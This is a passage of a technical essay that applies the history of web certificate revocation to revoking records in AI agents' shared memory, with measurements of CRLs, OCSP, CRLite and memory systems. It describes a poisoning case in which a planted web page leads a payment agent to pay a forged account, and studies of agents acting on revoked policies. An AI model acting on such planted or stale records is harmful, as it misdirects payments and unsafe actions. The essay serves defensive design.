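A failed renewal is less disruptive here than on the web. If the issuing service breaks down and keys expire, agents can still read everything in the store but can't write new records until the service is working again. Replacing each one-day key after twelve hours would leave another twelve hours for repairs before any agent had to stop writing.

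### When the content goes out of date

The 2025 ballot's sponsors described a certificate as a statement about one moment, which becomes less likely to be true as time passes. They added that revocation could not solve this without much larger changes to the system. CAs deal with it by checking the facts again. Let's Encrypt now lets a website reuse proof of domain control for 30 days. That period will fall to ten days in February 2027 and to seven hours in 2028, when nearly every renewal will involve a new check.

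An agent should check a claim again before extending the expiry date of the memory record that contains it. If the agent extends the date only because the record still looks plausible, it has no new evidence for the claim.

The internet's domain name system is a good model. Each answer from it carries a "time to live", after which a computer should fetch the answer again from the server responsible for that name. As APNIC notes, an expired time to live does not imply that anything has changed. A record of a supplier's bank details could carry a 30-day limit. Once the limit had passed, the payment agent would look up the account number again in the company's list of suppliers before paying. A 30-day limit would not have caught record A, which was new when the payment agent relied on it. For payments, the company would do better to set the limit to zero, so that the agent looks up the number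 every time.

Many records have no equivalent of that server. If a research note came from a web page that has since disappeared, nobody can check the note against the page again. The note can still serve as evidence of what the page contained on a certain day, and that claim does not go out of date. A note that a customer complained on 3 May needs no content limit either, but a note that the customer is dissatisfied does.

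## Delivering revocations to those who need them

Record A, with the forged account number, can cause harm within hours, long before any sensible expiry date, so the company has to revoke it and notify every agent that might read it. CAs and browser makers have tried several ways of notifying browsers of revoked certificates. Only the latest, which Firefox adopted in 2025, covers nearly all revocations without slowing the browser or revealing which sites its user visits.

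### Full revocation lists

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), which gives each revoked certificate's serial number, the date it was revoked and sometimes the reason. Each certificate contains the web address of the list that covers it. The browser downloads that list, checks the CA's signature and looks for the serial number. It can reuse the list until the list expires. The CA must publish a new list at least every seven days, even if nothing has changed.

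Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, measured how well this worked. In 74 scans of the internet's IPv4 addresses from October 2013 to March 2015, they found about five million valid website certificates. They also downloaded 2,800 revocation lists every day for six months. CAs had revoked over 8% of the unexpired certificates, mostly after Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a common encryption library that let attackers copy private keys from web servers. The share was just over 1% before Heartbleed and about 1% again in late 2024.

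Checking one certificate could use a lot of bandwidth because the browser had to download a whole list. An entry took 38 bytes on average. Half of the lists were smaller than 900 bytes, but those covered few certificates. For the median certificate, the list was 51 kB. Apple published the largest list, which was 76 MB and had over 2.6 million entries. CAs could have split their lists into smaller ones, but few did so thoroughly. GoDaddy had 322 lists, and its average certificate still depended on a list larger than 1 MB.

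CAs also paid for the downloads. Schanck's *Clubcards for the WebPKI* cites an estimate that the revocations after Heartbleed added $400,000 to one CA's monthly bandwidth bill.

### Asking the CA with OCSP

With OCSP, the browser sends the CA the serial number of one certificate. The CA returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", which the browser may reuse for between eight hours and ten days. A request and its answer together take about 1 kB, much less than a typical revocation list.

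The browser must wait for the answer before it can finish connecting. Chung, Lok and colleagues, in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, cite a median delay of 291 milliseconds in 2012 and 20 milliseconds in 2016, after most CAs had moved their answers to content delivery networks, which keep copies close to users. Firefox users waited longer than the 2016 median, with a median of 100 milliseconds according to *CRLite*, Mozilla's article on Firefox's new system.

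The CA's server also has to be working. *Is the web ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (Chung, 2019), a shorter account of the same study, reports that 36.8% of OCSP servers had at least one outage, typically for a few hours. Most browsers accepted a certificate if the server didn't answer, so an attacker could get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the request.

OCSP also exposes people's browsing. The CA learns which website someone is about to visit and from which IP address. Browsers usually send the request unencrypted, so anyone monitoring the connection can learn this too.

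Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, mainly for this reason. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, explains that even if a CA's policy is to keep no requests, it might retain them by accident or a government could compel it to collect them. The service was also a burden to run, with about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only in lists, which it began offering in 2022. Google's CA, Google Trust Services, also planned to drop OCSP, but postponed the date to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time to remove it from their software (*October 2025*, 2025).

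### Stapling and Must-Staple

With OCSP stapling, the website asks the CA in advance whether its certificate has been revoked, then sends the CA's signed answer to the browser along with the certificate. The browser doesn't need to contact the CA, so the visitor avoids the delay and the CA doesn't learn who is visiting. The website can't forge the answer because it doesn't have the CA's private key.

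Each website's administrator had to turn stapling on, and few did. Liu and colleagues found that only 3% of certificates were served exclusively by servers that supported it. Stapling also gave little protection against an impostor with a stolen key, who, as Helme points out, has no reason to staple an answer. The browser then has to ask the CA directly, and the impostor may be able to block that request.

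Must-Staple, a mark in the certificate, was meant to close this gap by requiring the browser to refuse the connection unless a valid answer comes with the certificate. A thief cannot remove the mark without invalidating the CA's signature. The thief could still staple a "good" answer from before the revocation until it expired, which could take up to ten days, but after that the certificate would be useless.

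For Must-Staple to work, CAs, web servers and browsers all had to support it reliably. Chung and colleagues found it in 0.02% of certificates in 2018, when Firefox was the only major browser that enforced it. The two web servers they tested, Apache and Nginx, did not fetch answers in advance, so a site that used the mark risked turning away its own visitors. In *Feature request*, a developer of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, replied that Must-Staple was "not on the roadmap" because their measurements showed it wasn't ready. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates with the mark in May 2025. Its *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* cites the lack of browser support and web servers that still put sites at risk of downtime.

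### Chrome's short list

Many browsers had stopped checking for revocation. Liu and colleagues built 244 test cases, each with its own certificates, and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No mobile browser checked for revocation. Two Android browsers requested stapled answers but connected even when the answer was "revoked". No desktop browser made all the necessary checks with its default settings.

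Google gathers revocations from the CAs' lists, selects some and sends them to every copy of Chrome in a short list called a CRLSet. Because the browser already has this list when it connects to a site, it can check for a revocation without sending a request, so the check doesn't reveal which site the user is visiting.

However, the list leaves out most revocations. Google capped the file at 250 kB, dropped any CA list with too many entries, and took only revocations with certain reason codes. Of the 11.5 million revocations that Liu and colleagues collected, 0.35% ever appeared in a CRLSet. Even for the thousand most popular websites, only 41 of 392 revocations appeared. Over 90% of the revocations that Google did include arrived within two days.

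In 2024 Google began to include certificates revoked because someone had stolen the key, which improves the selection considerably. The list still held only about 1% of all revocations in 2025 (35,000 of four million). Mozilla objects that nobody can reliably identify the dangerous revocations, because about half give no reason and some owners may not want to admit a theft.

### CRLite's filters

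CRLite also sends the browser a file in advance, but the file covers nearly every revoked certificate on the public web. Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues published the design in 2017. It relies on a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a certificate, a program hashes it in several ways, and each hash selects one bit to set to 1. To look up a certificate, the program computes the same hashes and checks those bits. If any of them is 0, the certificate is not in the filter. If all are 1, either the certificate is in the filter or other certificates happened to set the same bits.

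Such false alarms would normally make the filter unsafe for blocking websites. However, public logs now list nearly all certificates, so Mozilla's server can find every false alarm in advance and correct it:

1. It puts all the revoked certificates into a first filter.
2. It tests every sound certificate against that filter and puts the false alarms into a second filter.
3. It tests the revoked certificates against the second filter and puts those that match by accident into a third.
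4. It continues in this way until no errors remain.

The browser checks the filters in order until it finds one that does not contain the certificate. The certificate is sound if that filter is odd-numbered and revoked if it is even-numbered. If every filter contains the certificate, it is revoked when the number of filters is odd and sound when the number is even.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 certificates and CAs have revoked 10,000 of them. With the settings that Larisch and colleagues recommend, the first filter gives about 7,100 false alarms among the 990,000 sound certificates. About 5,000 revoked certificates match the second filter by accident, about 3,500 false alarms match the third, and so on. For *r* revoked certificates out of *n*, all the filters together take about

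1.44 *r* log₂(*n*/*r*) + 4.2 *r* bits

which is 17 kB here. A list at 38 bytes an entry would take 380 kB.

The method works only if the builder knows every certificate that a browser might look up. Ristić (2025), in *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking*, notes that nobody could compile a complete set of revocation lists before public logging of certificates became widespread in 2018. CAs later also had to report their lists' addresses to a shared database.

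Larisch and colleagues estimated a first download of 10 MB and daily updates of 580 kB. The web then grew, and by mid-2024 Mozilla's version needed 18 MB every ten days plus 800 kB a day, or about 26 MB over ten days. Mozilla considered this too much data to turn the system on for everyone.

### Clubcards

Schanck, who works at Mozilla, cut the size by more than half with a new data structure called a clubcard, which needs only two levels. The first is again a filter that lets some unrevoked certificates through by accident. The second is a table that gives the correct answer for every certificate that passes the first.

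The table stores a row of bits *y*. For each certificate *u* that passed the first level, a hash function *g* selects some of those bits, and the builder chooses *y* so that

g(u) · y = 0 if *u* is revoked, and 1 if it is sound

where the product means adding up the selected bits and keeping only whether the sum is even (0) or odd (1). Each certificate contributes one equation and each bit of *y* is an unknown, so a program can solve for *y* in the same way as any system of linear equations. The table needs only about 2% more bits than there are certificates to distinguish. The first level works similarly, with *k* rows of bits in place of one, and a sound certificate passes it with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The total size is about

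1.02 (*rk* + *r* + (*n* − *r*)/2ᵏ) bits

With 10,000 revoked certificates in a million and *k* = 6, that is 10.9 kB instead of 17.

Clubcards also save space by encoding each CA's certificates separately. If *r* of *n* certificates were revoked at random, no encoding could use fewer than about *n* H(*r*/*n*) bits on average, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). But some CAs revoke far more than others. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (Korzhitskii, 2021) reports that GoDaddy revoked 34.5% of its certificates before they expired, while Let's Encrypt revoked 0.35%, excluding one mass revocation. H(*p*) is close to zero when almost all or almost none of a group is revoked, so separate groups need fewer bits in total.

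On 31 October 2024, the web had 903 million unexpired certificates, of which 8.7 million were revoked. The clubcard encoded these revocations in 7.0 MB, compared with 15.1 MB for the old design and a theoretical minimum of 8.8 MB without grouping.

Schanck's averages for late 2024 are a 6.7 MB download every 22 days and a 26.8 kB update every six hours in between. The second figure assumes a compression method that Firefox did not yet support, and the updates browsers downloaded were about 54 kB. The covered certificates accounted for about 93% of the checks by users of Firefox's test version. Most of the other checks probably involved new certificates or private CAs.

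Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137, in April 2025. It now sends a 4 MB file every 45 days, with updates every 12 hours, for an average of 300 kB a day. The CAs' full revocation lists total 300 MB. As CRLite replaced OCSP, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Firefox 142 stopped using OCSP for ordinary website certificates.

Programs other than browsers are further behind, which matters because many agents connect to websites without a browser. Ochtman writes in *Upki* that Linux software outside browsers does not check for revocation at all, whereas Windows and macOS provide a service for it. Upki is a project to bring CRLite's data to such programs. *upki preview for ubuntu* (2026) describes an experimental version that works with OpenSSL, an encryption library that many Linux programs use.

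### Status from a central store

Delivery is easier inside the company's shared memory. A browser gets a certificate from a website and has to find out its status from someone else. The forty agents get every record from one store, which can leave out revoked records or send each record's status with it, as stapling does for certificates. This adds no extra request to wait for and no new loss of privacy, because every read already goes through the store. Must-Staple failed because it needed action from many independent organisations, but the company controls all the software involved.

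Someone could still tamper with the store, so a separate revocation service should sign the status together with the record's identifier, its version and an expiry time. An attacker could replay a "current" status signed before the record was revoked, so each status should expire soon after it is signed.

Renewing a million statuses every hour would take about 280 signatures a second, which an ordinary computer can manage. The service could instead sign one list of all revoked records every hour. The agents' software would check each record against the list and treat any record not on it as current.

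The service also has to keep revocations longer than CAs do. Korzhitskii tracked about a million revoked certificates for 100 days after they expired. All of those from Let's Encrypt stopped showing as revoked within three days. Another 589, from 13 other CAs, changed from "revoked" to "good". This does little harm in browsers, which reject expired certificates anyway, but if a memory record's revocation disappeared, agents would start to trust that record again.

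### Caches, exports and offline agents

The store can report a revocation only when an agent reads from it. Once a record has been copied elsewhere, the company has the same delivery problem as a certificate authority.

| Where the copy is | How the revocation gets there | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's cache or context window | The agent's software checks the latest list before acting | The time between lists |
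| Another company's memory | That company downloads the list | The time between its downloads |
| An agent without a network connection | The agent downloads the list when it reconnects | As long as it stays offline |
| A backup | Staff apply the latest list before letting agents use the restored store | None, if they do it in that order |

Suppose the payment agent reads record A at 9:00 and the company revokes it at 9:10. The forged account number stays in the agent's context window, and nothing prompts the store to send an update. Before the agent makes the payment at 11:00, its software needs to check the record again.

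Restoring a backup can accidentally undo revocations. If the company restores last week's copy of the store, the records it has revoked since then come back marked as current. The company should therefore keep the list of revoked records separate from the store.

An exported record should include the address of the revocation list that covers it, as a certificate does. Liu and colleagues found 4,384 certificates with no usable address for either a list or an OCSP server, so no browser could check whether they had been revoked. The record must also keep its original identifier. If the importing company gives it a new number and discards the old one, the record will no longer match its entry on the list. Keeping the original identifier doesn't help with a summary such as record B, which has its own identifier.

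The company should publish a new revocation list on schedule, even when it has revoked nothing new, and give each list an expiry time. Otherwise, an agent that receives no new list cannot tell whether its updates are being blocked or the company has revoked nothing.

### A list of 10,000 revoked records

Suppose the company has revoked 10,000 of its 1,000,000 records and each record has a 16-byte identifier. The list takes

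10,000 × 16 bytes = 160 kB

plus 64 bytes for a signature. If all forty agents download the full list every hour, they transfer about 154 MB a day between them, which is very little for a company network. An agent with a poor connection could fetch only the changes. With 30 new revocations a day, that would be about half a kilobyte.

Schanck happened to run a simulation with the same numbers, 10,000 revoked items in 1,000,000, so it is possible to compare other ways of storing the list:

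| Encoding | Size |
|---|---|
| List of 16-byte identifiers | 160 kB |
| One bit for each record | 125 kB |
| One bit for each record, compressed | 12.8 kB |
| Clubcard | 11.1 kB |
| Theoretical minimum | 10.1 kB |

The company should use the plain list. A clubcard would save each agent 149 kB per download, but it gives reliable answers only for records that existed when someone built it, and agents write new ones all day. CRLite handles this by including the periods its file covers, so that Firefox can check newer certificates another way. A plain list doesn't need this, because a new record is not on it. Anyone can also read the list and see what the company has revoked.

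With a billion records and the same share revoked, the list would be 160 MB and a clubcard about 11 MB, so compression would become worthwhile. The compressed bits would be nearly as small as a clubcard and are much simpler to build. They require the records to be numbered consecutively, which a company can do in its own store. A new record's number would be past the end of the row of bits, so a reader would know that the row didn't cover it.

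Old entries have to stay on the company's list. At 10,000 revocations a year, the list would reach 1.6 MB after ten years, which is still manageable.

Revoking records in groups saves more space than compression does. Listing all 30,000 records that the research agent signed with its stolen key would take 480 kB, whereas an entry for the key itself could take 16 bytes. Schanck calculated a similar saving for a mass revocation. If a CA with 180 million certificates revoked all 14 million that it issued in one bad week, the revocations would take up 10.6 MB in a clubcard grouped only by CA. Grouping the certificates by expiry time as well would reduce that to 0.27 MB, because nearly every group would be either wholly revoked or almost untouched. A single entry for a key works only if the company wants to reject everything the key signed, including the genuine records.

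### Asking another organisation about a record

Suppose the company also imports records about its suppliers' finances from a credit agency. The agency may later revoke some of them, so the company's agents could check each record with the agency's server before using it. The agency would then learn which suppliers the company was looking at and when. Several requests about one supplier in one afternoon might reveal a negotiation. This can expose more than OCSP does, because an OCSP request identifies only a website, while a memory record may concern one person or one deal.

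Downloading the agency's full list avoids this, because the agency learns only that the company has fetched the list, as every customer does. The download also uses less data. If the forty agents together read 20,000 imported records a day and asked about each one, the requests would total about 26 MB a day, assuming the average of 1.3 kB per request that Larisch and colleagues measured for OCSP. A list of 10,000 revoked records would be 160 kB.

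The identifiers on a shared list should be random numbers. If they were hashes of the records, anyone with the list could guess the text of a revoked record, hash the guess and look for a match. That would be easy for a short record with a predictable form, such as a supplier's name followed by a credit rating.

If the agency offers no list, the company's store can query the agency about all the imported records on a fixed schedule, whether or not any agent has read them, and send the answers to the agents. The agency already knows which records it supplied, so these requests reveal almost nothing new. The answers may be a few hours old when an agent uses them. Before a very large payment, the company might choose to get an up-to-the-minute answer, even though the request would reveal its interest in one supplier.

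## Enforcing a revocation when a record is read

A revocation has no effect unless the reader acts on it. When a CA does not answer an OCSP request, a browser can either accept the certificate anyway (soft-fail) or refuse it (hard-fail). The major browsers soft-failed for most of OCSP's history.

*Revocation doesn't work* (Langley, ImperialViolet blog, 2011) tested how browsers respond when a revocation check fails. Langley ran their traffic through a program that let secure connections pass but answered every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer and Safari connected without any sign of a problem. Firefox on Windows only removed the badge it showed for websites with specially vetted owners. Chrome on Windows and Mac showed a small warning, which Langley expected many people to ignore.

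### Langley's argument against soft-fail

To use a revoked certificate, an attacker has to intercept the victim's connection to the website. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley argued that an attacker who can do this can usually defeat the revocation check too. Someone who runs a fake Wi-Fi hotspot can block the check, and a browser that uses soft-fail will then accept the certificate. An attacker near the website's own servers may be unable to block the check, but can pass the tests CAs use to confirm control of a domain, and so can get new, unrevoked certificates.

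Chrome stopped making most of these checks in 2012 and relied on the short list that Google sends it. An attacker can block that list too, but must keep blocking it from the moment of revocation, whereas they need to block an OCSP check only during the attack. The company's agents download an hourly list of revoked records, which has the same advantage.

GRC, a software company that defended soft-fail, objected in *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* that not every attacker is well placed on the network. Langley answered in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that an attacker who cannot intercept the connection cannot use the certificate. GRC also argued that a browser might have downloaded the CA's full revocation list before the attack began. Langley replied in *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) that browsers preferred OCSP. Windows fetched a full list only after storing 50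 OCSP answers for one CA certificate. Because CAs split their lists, that list probably did not cover the site under attack.

Langley made an exception for signed programs and documents. Someone can email a malicious program without controlling the recipient's network, so even a soft-fail check makes the attack considerably harder. Memory records are like emailed programs in this respect. The attacker behind record A only had to publish a web page, which doesn't let them block messages between the payment agent and the company's store.

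### What hard-fail would have broken

Ristić (2025) points out in *The Slow Death of OCSP* that hard-fail protects someone under attack, because the browser proceeds only if it can establish that the certificate is still valid. But hard-fail would also have broken a lot of ordinary browsing. A hotel's Wi-Fi network often shows a login page over a secure connection and blocks all other traffic, including OCSP requests, until the guest logs in. A browser that required an OCSP response would refuse the login page, and the guest could never get online.

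An outage at a CA would have been worse, because every website with that CA's certificates would have become unreachable. Langley's example was six hours of downtime at Verisign, then a large CA. Attackers could also have taken many websites offline by overloading one CA's OCSP server. Chung's measurements showed that such servers failed fairly often even without an attack.

Unmitigated Risk's *Hard revocation checking and why it's not here yet* accepts that the servers were slow and unreliable but denies that this was "insurmountable". Ristić's history explains why CAs did not improve them sooner. OCSP became a standard in 1999, but Internet Explorer did not turn it on by default until 2006, Firefox until 2008 and Apple until 2011. CAs spent little on their servers because there was little traffic to serve. By the time CAs improved the servers, soft-fail was the norm.

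Ristić adds that strict checking could still work in a private environment where one party controls both ends. The company's shared memory is such an environment. No hotel login page blocks an agent from reaching the store, and if the store is down, the agent has no records to check anyway.

### Five memory systems and an outdated policy

Shen and colleagues tested whether agent-memory systems enforce revocations. Many of these systems mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it, which preserves the history for audits. The researchers loaded five of them with a revoked policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and passed the results to an agent that had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one did not. The researchers ran every scenario ten times with each of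 nine models, for 810 trials per system.

The old policy got into memory in two ways. In the first, the researchers wrote it directly as a revoked record. Two systems, cognee and langmem, then kept no copy of it, and a third, mem0, hid it from searches. In the second, the researchers supplied plain text that contradicted the old policy, and the system had to work out for itself that the policy no longer applied. Across both tests, enforcement failed in three ways:

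| Failure | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| The system never recorded the revocation | cognee, langmem and mem0, when given plain text (none of nine scenarios recorded) |
| The system recorded it but did not show it to the application | Zep |
| The system recorded and showed it, but search still returned the record | Graphiti by default, and mem0 with one setting changed |

The researchers could measure the full effect only for the third failure. Graphiti and the altered mem0 returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. The researchers attribute the ranking to wording, because outdated policies tended to sound more absolute. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%).

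Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials in the four scenarios where nothing in their standing instructions forbade it, and in 12.9% of trials in the five where an explicit rule forbade it. Most of the unsafe actions in those five came from one scenario about deleting backups, where the rule allowed an exception and the revoked policy stated that it took precedence. Rates by model ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33.3%. More capable models did not do consistently better, which makes sense because the retrieved text did not show which policy was current.

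### Filtering at the store

The researchers repeated the 1,620 trials with several defences.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Filter on the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter at the store that leaves out revoked records | 0% |

The instruction helped little because the agent could not tell which facts had been superseded. The researchers gave the filter on actions the text of the revoked policies, an advantage that no real deployment would have.

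The clearest evidence comes from running mem0 twice on identical data, changing only whether search hides expired records. With those records hidden, which is the default, there were no unsafe actions in 810 trials. With them visible, there were 341, and 39 of the 81 combinations of scenario and model went from safe to unsafe.

Even under the default setting, an agent that requests an expired record by its identifier still gets it, according to Mem0's documentation, *Memory Expiration*. If mem0 cannot read an expiry date, it treats the record as unexpired, so that a typo never makes a memory silently disappear. Treating unreadable dates this way is soft-fail again, and the company can avoid it by rejecting such dates when agents write records.

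A check on an agent's tools acts after the agent has read the revoked record, which was too late in tests by Shen and colleagues. They gave agents imitation tools, including a command line, and a revoked policy that permitted dangerous uses of them. Agents used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of runs. A guardrail that refused dangerous commands did not change that figure, because the revoked policy also led agents to actions that the guardrail did not recognise as dangerous. Filtering out the revoked policy at the store cut the figure to 2.2%.

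The store filter applies only to the revoked record itself, so it misses any new record where an agent has stored a conclusion based on the revoked one.

### A guard in front of the store

Zep's interface gives an application nothing to filter on. Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that inspects search results before the agent sees them. It first removes any record that the memory system has marked as revoked. It then looks for contradictions among the rest. Two records count as being about the same subject if

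(content words they share) / (content words in the shorter record) ≥ 0.45

Two records contradict each other if they also contain a pair of opposites, give entirely different quantities or differ in their number of negations. The guard withholds the older record.

Where the memory system exposed its marks, the guard also cut unsafe actions to zero, as expected, since it reads the same marks as the store filter. The guard's second step helped more with mem0 when the researchers supplied plain text and mem0 recorded no revocation. In that case, agents took no unsafe actions with the guard, compared with 5 and 24 in 810 trials with the store filter under mem0's two settings. On Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315, because Zep had split policies into several facts and revoked only some of them.

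In the plain-text tests, the guard also wrongly withheld 22 of the 132 current facts that the systems returned. On cognee, unsafe actions rose from 44 to 53 with the guard on. An earlier version did much worse because, when two conflicting records had no dates, it treated the one higher in the search results as newer. On one system, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%. The released version keeps both records in such cases and reports the conflict.

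### How far the results apply

The revoked records in these tests were the operator's own outdated policies, and nobody signed anything. Signatures would not have changed the outcome, since the operator would have validly signed both the old policy and the new one. The tests did not measure how often agents would act on a revoked forgery such as record A. The 43.1% figure also depends on nine scenarios that the researchers wrote, and half of it comes from a mem0 setting that users must turn on.

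Zep's result comes from its community edition. *Facts*, the documentation for Zep's hosted service, shows a block of text that gives the model each fact and the dates between which it applied.

Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, found the same fault in Graphiti with a different test of 150 real facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts, but its default search ignored the marks and put the current fact first for only 34.7% of questions. Putting the unmarked facts first raised this to 83.3%. Murshed also found that mem0's step for comparing new memories with old ones was in one release but missing from a later one. The company should therefore keep a revoked test record in its store and confirm after every software update that no agent can retrieve it.

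### Missing answers and ignored answers

Browsers and memory systems both let revoked items through, but hard-fail would have helped only the browsers.

| Case | Where the revocation was | Effect of a hard-fail rule |
|---|---|---|
| Browser whose OCSP check an attacker blocked | At the CA, out of reach | Stops the attack |
| cognee, langmem and mem0, given plain text | Nowhere, because the system never recorded it | None, because the record looks current |
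| Zep | In the store, hidden from the application | Refuses every record, sound or not |
| Graphiti | In the search results, next to the record | None, because the answer did arrive |

The browser could not find out whether a certificate had been revoked, whereas Zep and Graphiti had the revocation status of their records, but Zep hid it and Graphiti ignored it. The web's nearest equivalent to Graphiti is the pair of Android browsers that ignored a stapled "revoked" response. Browser makers had to choose between security and availability, but a memory system can leave out records it has already marked as revoked without making any sound record unavailable.

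The first memory failure needs a different remedy, because a filter cannot apply a revocation that the system never recorded. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes MemStrata, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, and retires the old value when a new one arrives. It returned outdated facts in about 0% of cases, compared with 15% to 40% for ordinary retrieval. The company can revoke record A by putting the record's identifier on its revocation list, so that it doesn't have to rely on the system to infer from newer facts that the record is outdated.

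The company should not leave the check to the agent's judgment either. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), an agent received six short memories and could look up the sources of two before making a decision. One memory contained a prohibition that a newer record had withdrawn. In the main test, with six models, agents looked up that memory's source only 20.1% of the time and followed the outdated prohibition in 77.3% of the relevant trials. When the software used one of the two lookups on that memory, the number of decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The models used the correction when they had it but rarely looked for it. Comparing a retrieved record with a downloaded list takes very little computation, so the agents' software can check every record it retrieves.

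### Signing what the agent received

After the payment to the attacker, the company would want to know exactly what text the payment agent received and which keys its software accepted at that moment. Ferro and Schrock (2026), in *Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body, propose a signed receipt for this purpose. An adapter, the program that fetches records for the model, produces it as follows:

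1. It verifies the candidate records and notes the time and the keyring it used.
2. It selects records under a fixed policy and counts the ones it leaves out under four reasons: failed authentication, invalid format, exclusion by policy and lack of space.
3. It prepares the exact text of each selected record, including a trust label, and hashes it.
4. It joins the texts in order, hashes the result and signs the whole receipt with its own key.

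The receipt also contains hashes of the agent's request, the selection policy and the keyring. Suppose the company removes the research agent's stolen key from the keyrings at noon on 20 March. The keyring's hash changes, so an investigator can tell from the receipt for a 3 p.m. payment whether the payment agent's adapter was still accepting the stolen key. The investigator needs a saved copy of each version of the keyring, because nobody can recover the keys from the hash.

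The keyring hash does not show which individual records the company had revoked. The company could fix this by including its current revocation list in the policy that the adapter hashes. The receipt also gives only the total number of excluded records, not their identifiers or how many were revoked. An investigator could confirm that record A was among the delivered texts, but if it was missing, the receipt would not show whether the adapter had withheld it or never found it.

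An attacker could replay an old receipt, so anyone relying on one has to set a maximum age. In the draft's words, "A valid signature does not make a stale trust decision current." Each receipt must also include a statement that it does not establish whether the model used the text or whether anyone authorised the resulting action. A compromised adapter could sign a false receipt, and an uncompromised one that failed to filter out a revoked record would produce a valid receipt for it. The receipt would help the company find the fault afterwards but would not have prevented the payment.

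The draft builds on a memory format that has stricter rules for reading records. In *The ApertoMemory Format* (Ferro, 2026), each record contains a trust level, but the reader's software must not rely on it. The software works out the level from the current keyring at every read, so removing a key changes the status of everything that key signed without rewriting any records. The software must withhold records it cannot authenticate unless someone explicitly asks for them, and it must report how many it has withheld so that users can tell tampering from deletion. The format does not yet enforce expiry dates, so an expired record still reaches the agent.

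### Refusing, labelling or asking a person

If the company has revoked a record, its software should withhold it from every agent, whatever the task, but an investigator can request it explicitly. A record is harder to handle when its status is unknown, for example because the revocation service is down and the latest list has expired.

When an agent can't get a current revocation list, whether it should use a record anyway (soft-fail) depends on what the record would justify. Suppose the list is a day old and lacks about 30 revocations. A record chosen at random from the 1,000,000 has a 0.003% chance of being one of those 30. On a $50,000 payment, that is an expected loss of $1.50, which is less than the cost of interrupting an accountant. But that estimate doesn't apply if an attacker has planted a forged account number and can take the revocation service offline, because the record is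 then no longer a random one. This is Langley's objection to soft-fail.

| What the record would justify | Example | What to do while its status is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An action that is easy to correct | Drafting an internal summary | Use the record, labelled with its date and "status not checked" |
| A costly action, when another source exists | Paying a supplier | Refuse the record and look up the account number in the company's list of suppliers |
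| A costly action, when no other source exists | Giving a contractor access to customer data | Ask a person |
| Holding back | "Phone this supplier before paying" | Keep following the record |

The last row differs because withholding a restriction can be more dangerous than obeying one that no longer applies. The early version of Shen and colleagues' guard caused its unsafe actions by withholding a current prohibition. Obeying an outdated restriction can also cause problems, as in Nakayashiki's scenarios, but the company can usually correct them once the service is back.

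Labels work well for facts that have merely gone out of date. In one of Murshed's tests, a model received both old and current facts and answered 32.7% of questions correctly without dates and 98.3% with them. A second model improved from 68.4% to 95.7%. But the newest fact was always the right one in that test. Record A would have carried a newer date than the supplier's genuine account number, so a date label would have made the forgery more convincing.

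Refusing a record can leave an agent without something it needs. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rejoin a team after an absence. Their software checks each old record separately for authorisation, date, relevance to the task and origin. If the remaining records do not cover the agent's unfinished duties, it blocks or resets the agent's return instead of letting it continue with a gap. In one set of tests, it kept 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of the invalid. Starting the agent with an empty memory removed all the invalid information, but all the valid information was lost with it. In another set of tests, where the updates stated explicitly what they replaced, the checks brought no consistent gain.

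A second opinion helps only if it draws on a different source. Shen and colleagues had a second agent answer an independently worded question about the same policy, using the same store. In 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent chose the unsafe action, the second did too. A person who checks the agent's request against the same memory could be misled in the same way. To check a new supplier's bank details, the person should phone the supplier on a number that did not come from the store.

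## Sorting old records after a signing key is stolen

The company can revoke record A by its identifier because it knows that A is false. The theft of the research agent's key is harder to deal with because the key has signed 30,000 genuine records and an unknown number of forgeries, all of which pass the signature check.

Websites seldom have to sort old records after a signing key is stolen, but software makers do. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, studied what happens when the keys that developers use to sign Windows programs are stolen. A developer may have signed thousands of files with one such key, and people go on installing them for years. Similarly, an editor may want to check a camera's signature on a news photograph a decade later. Memory records are like these programs and photographs because people may still rely on them long after they are signed.

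### Trusted timestamps

The signer fills in a record's time field, so a thief with the key can backdate a forgery. A trusted timestamp, in which someone other than the signer attests to the time, guards against this.

Windows developers get a trusted timestamp as follows:

1. The developer signs the program.
2. The signing software sends a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority.
3. The authority adds the current time, signs the hash and the time together with its own key, and returns the result.
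4. The developer attaches this timestamp to the program.

The timestamp shows that the signature existed by the recorded time, but not who used the key. A thief can get a genuine timestamp for a forgery made today, but cannot backdate it to last month without also stealing the timestamping authority's key. Sigstore's log provides the same evidence for signatures made with its ten-minute certificates.

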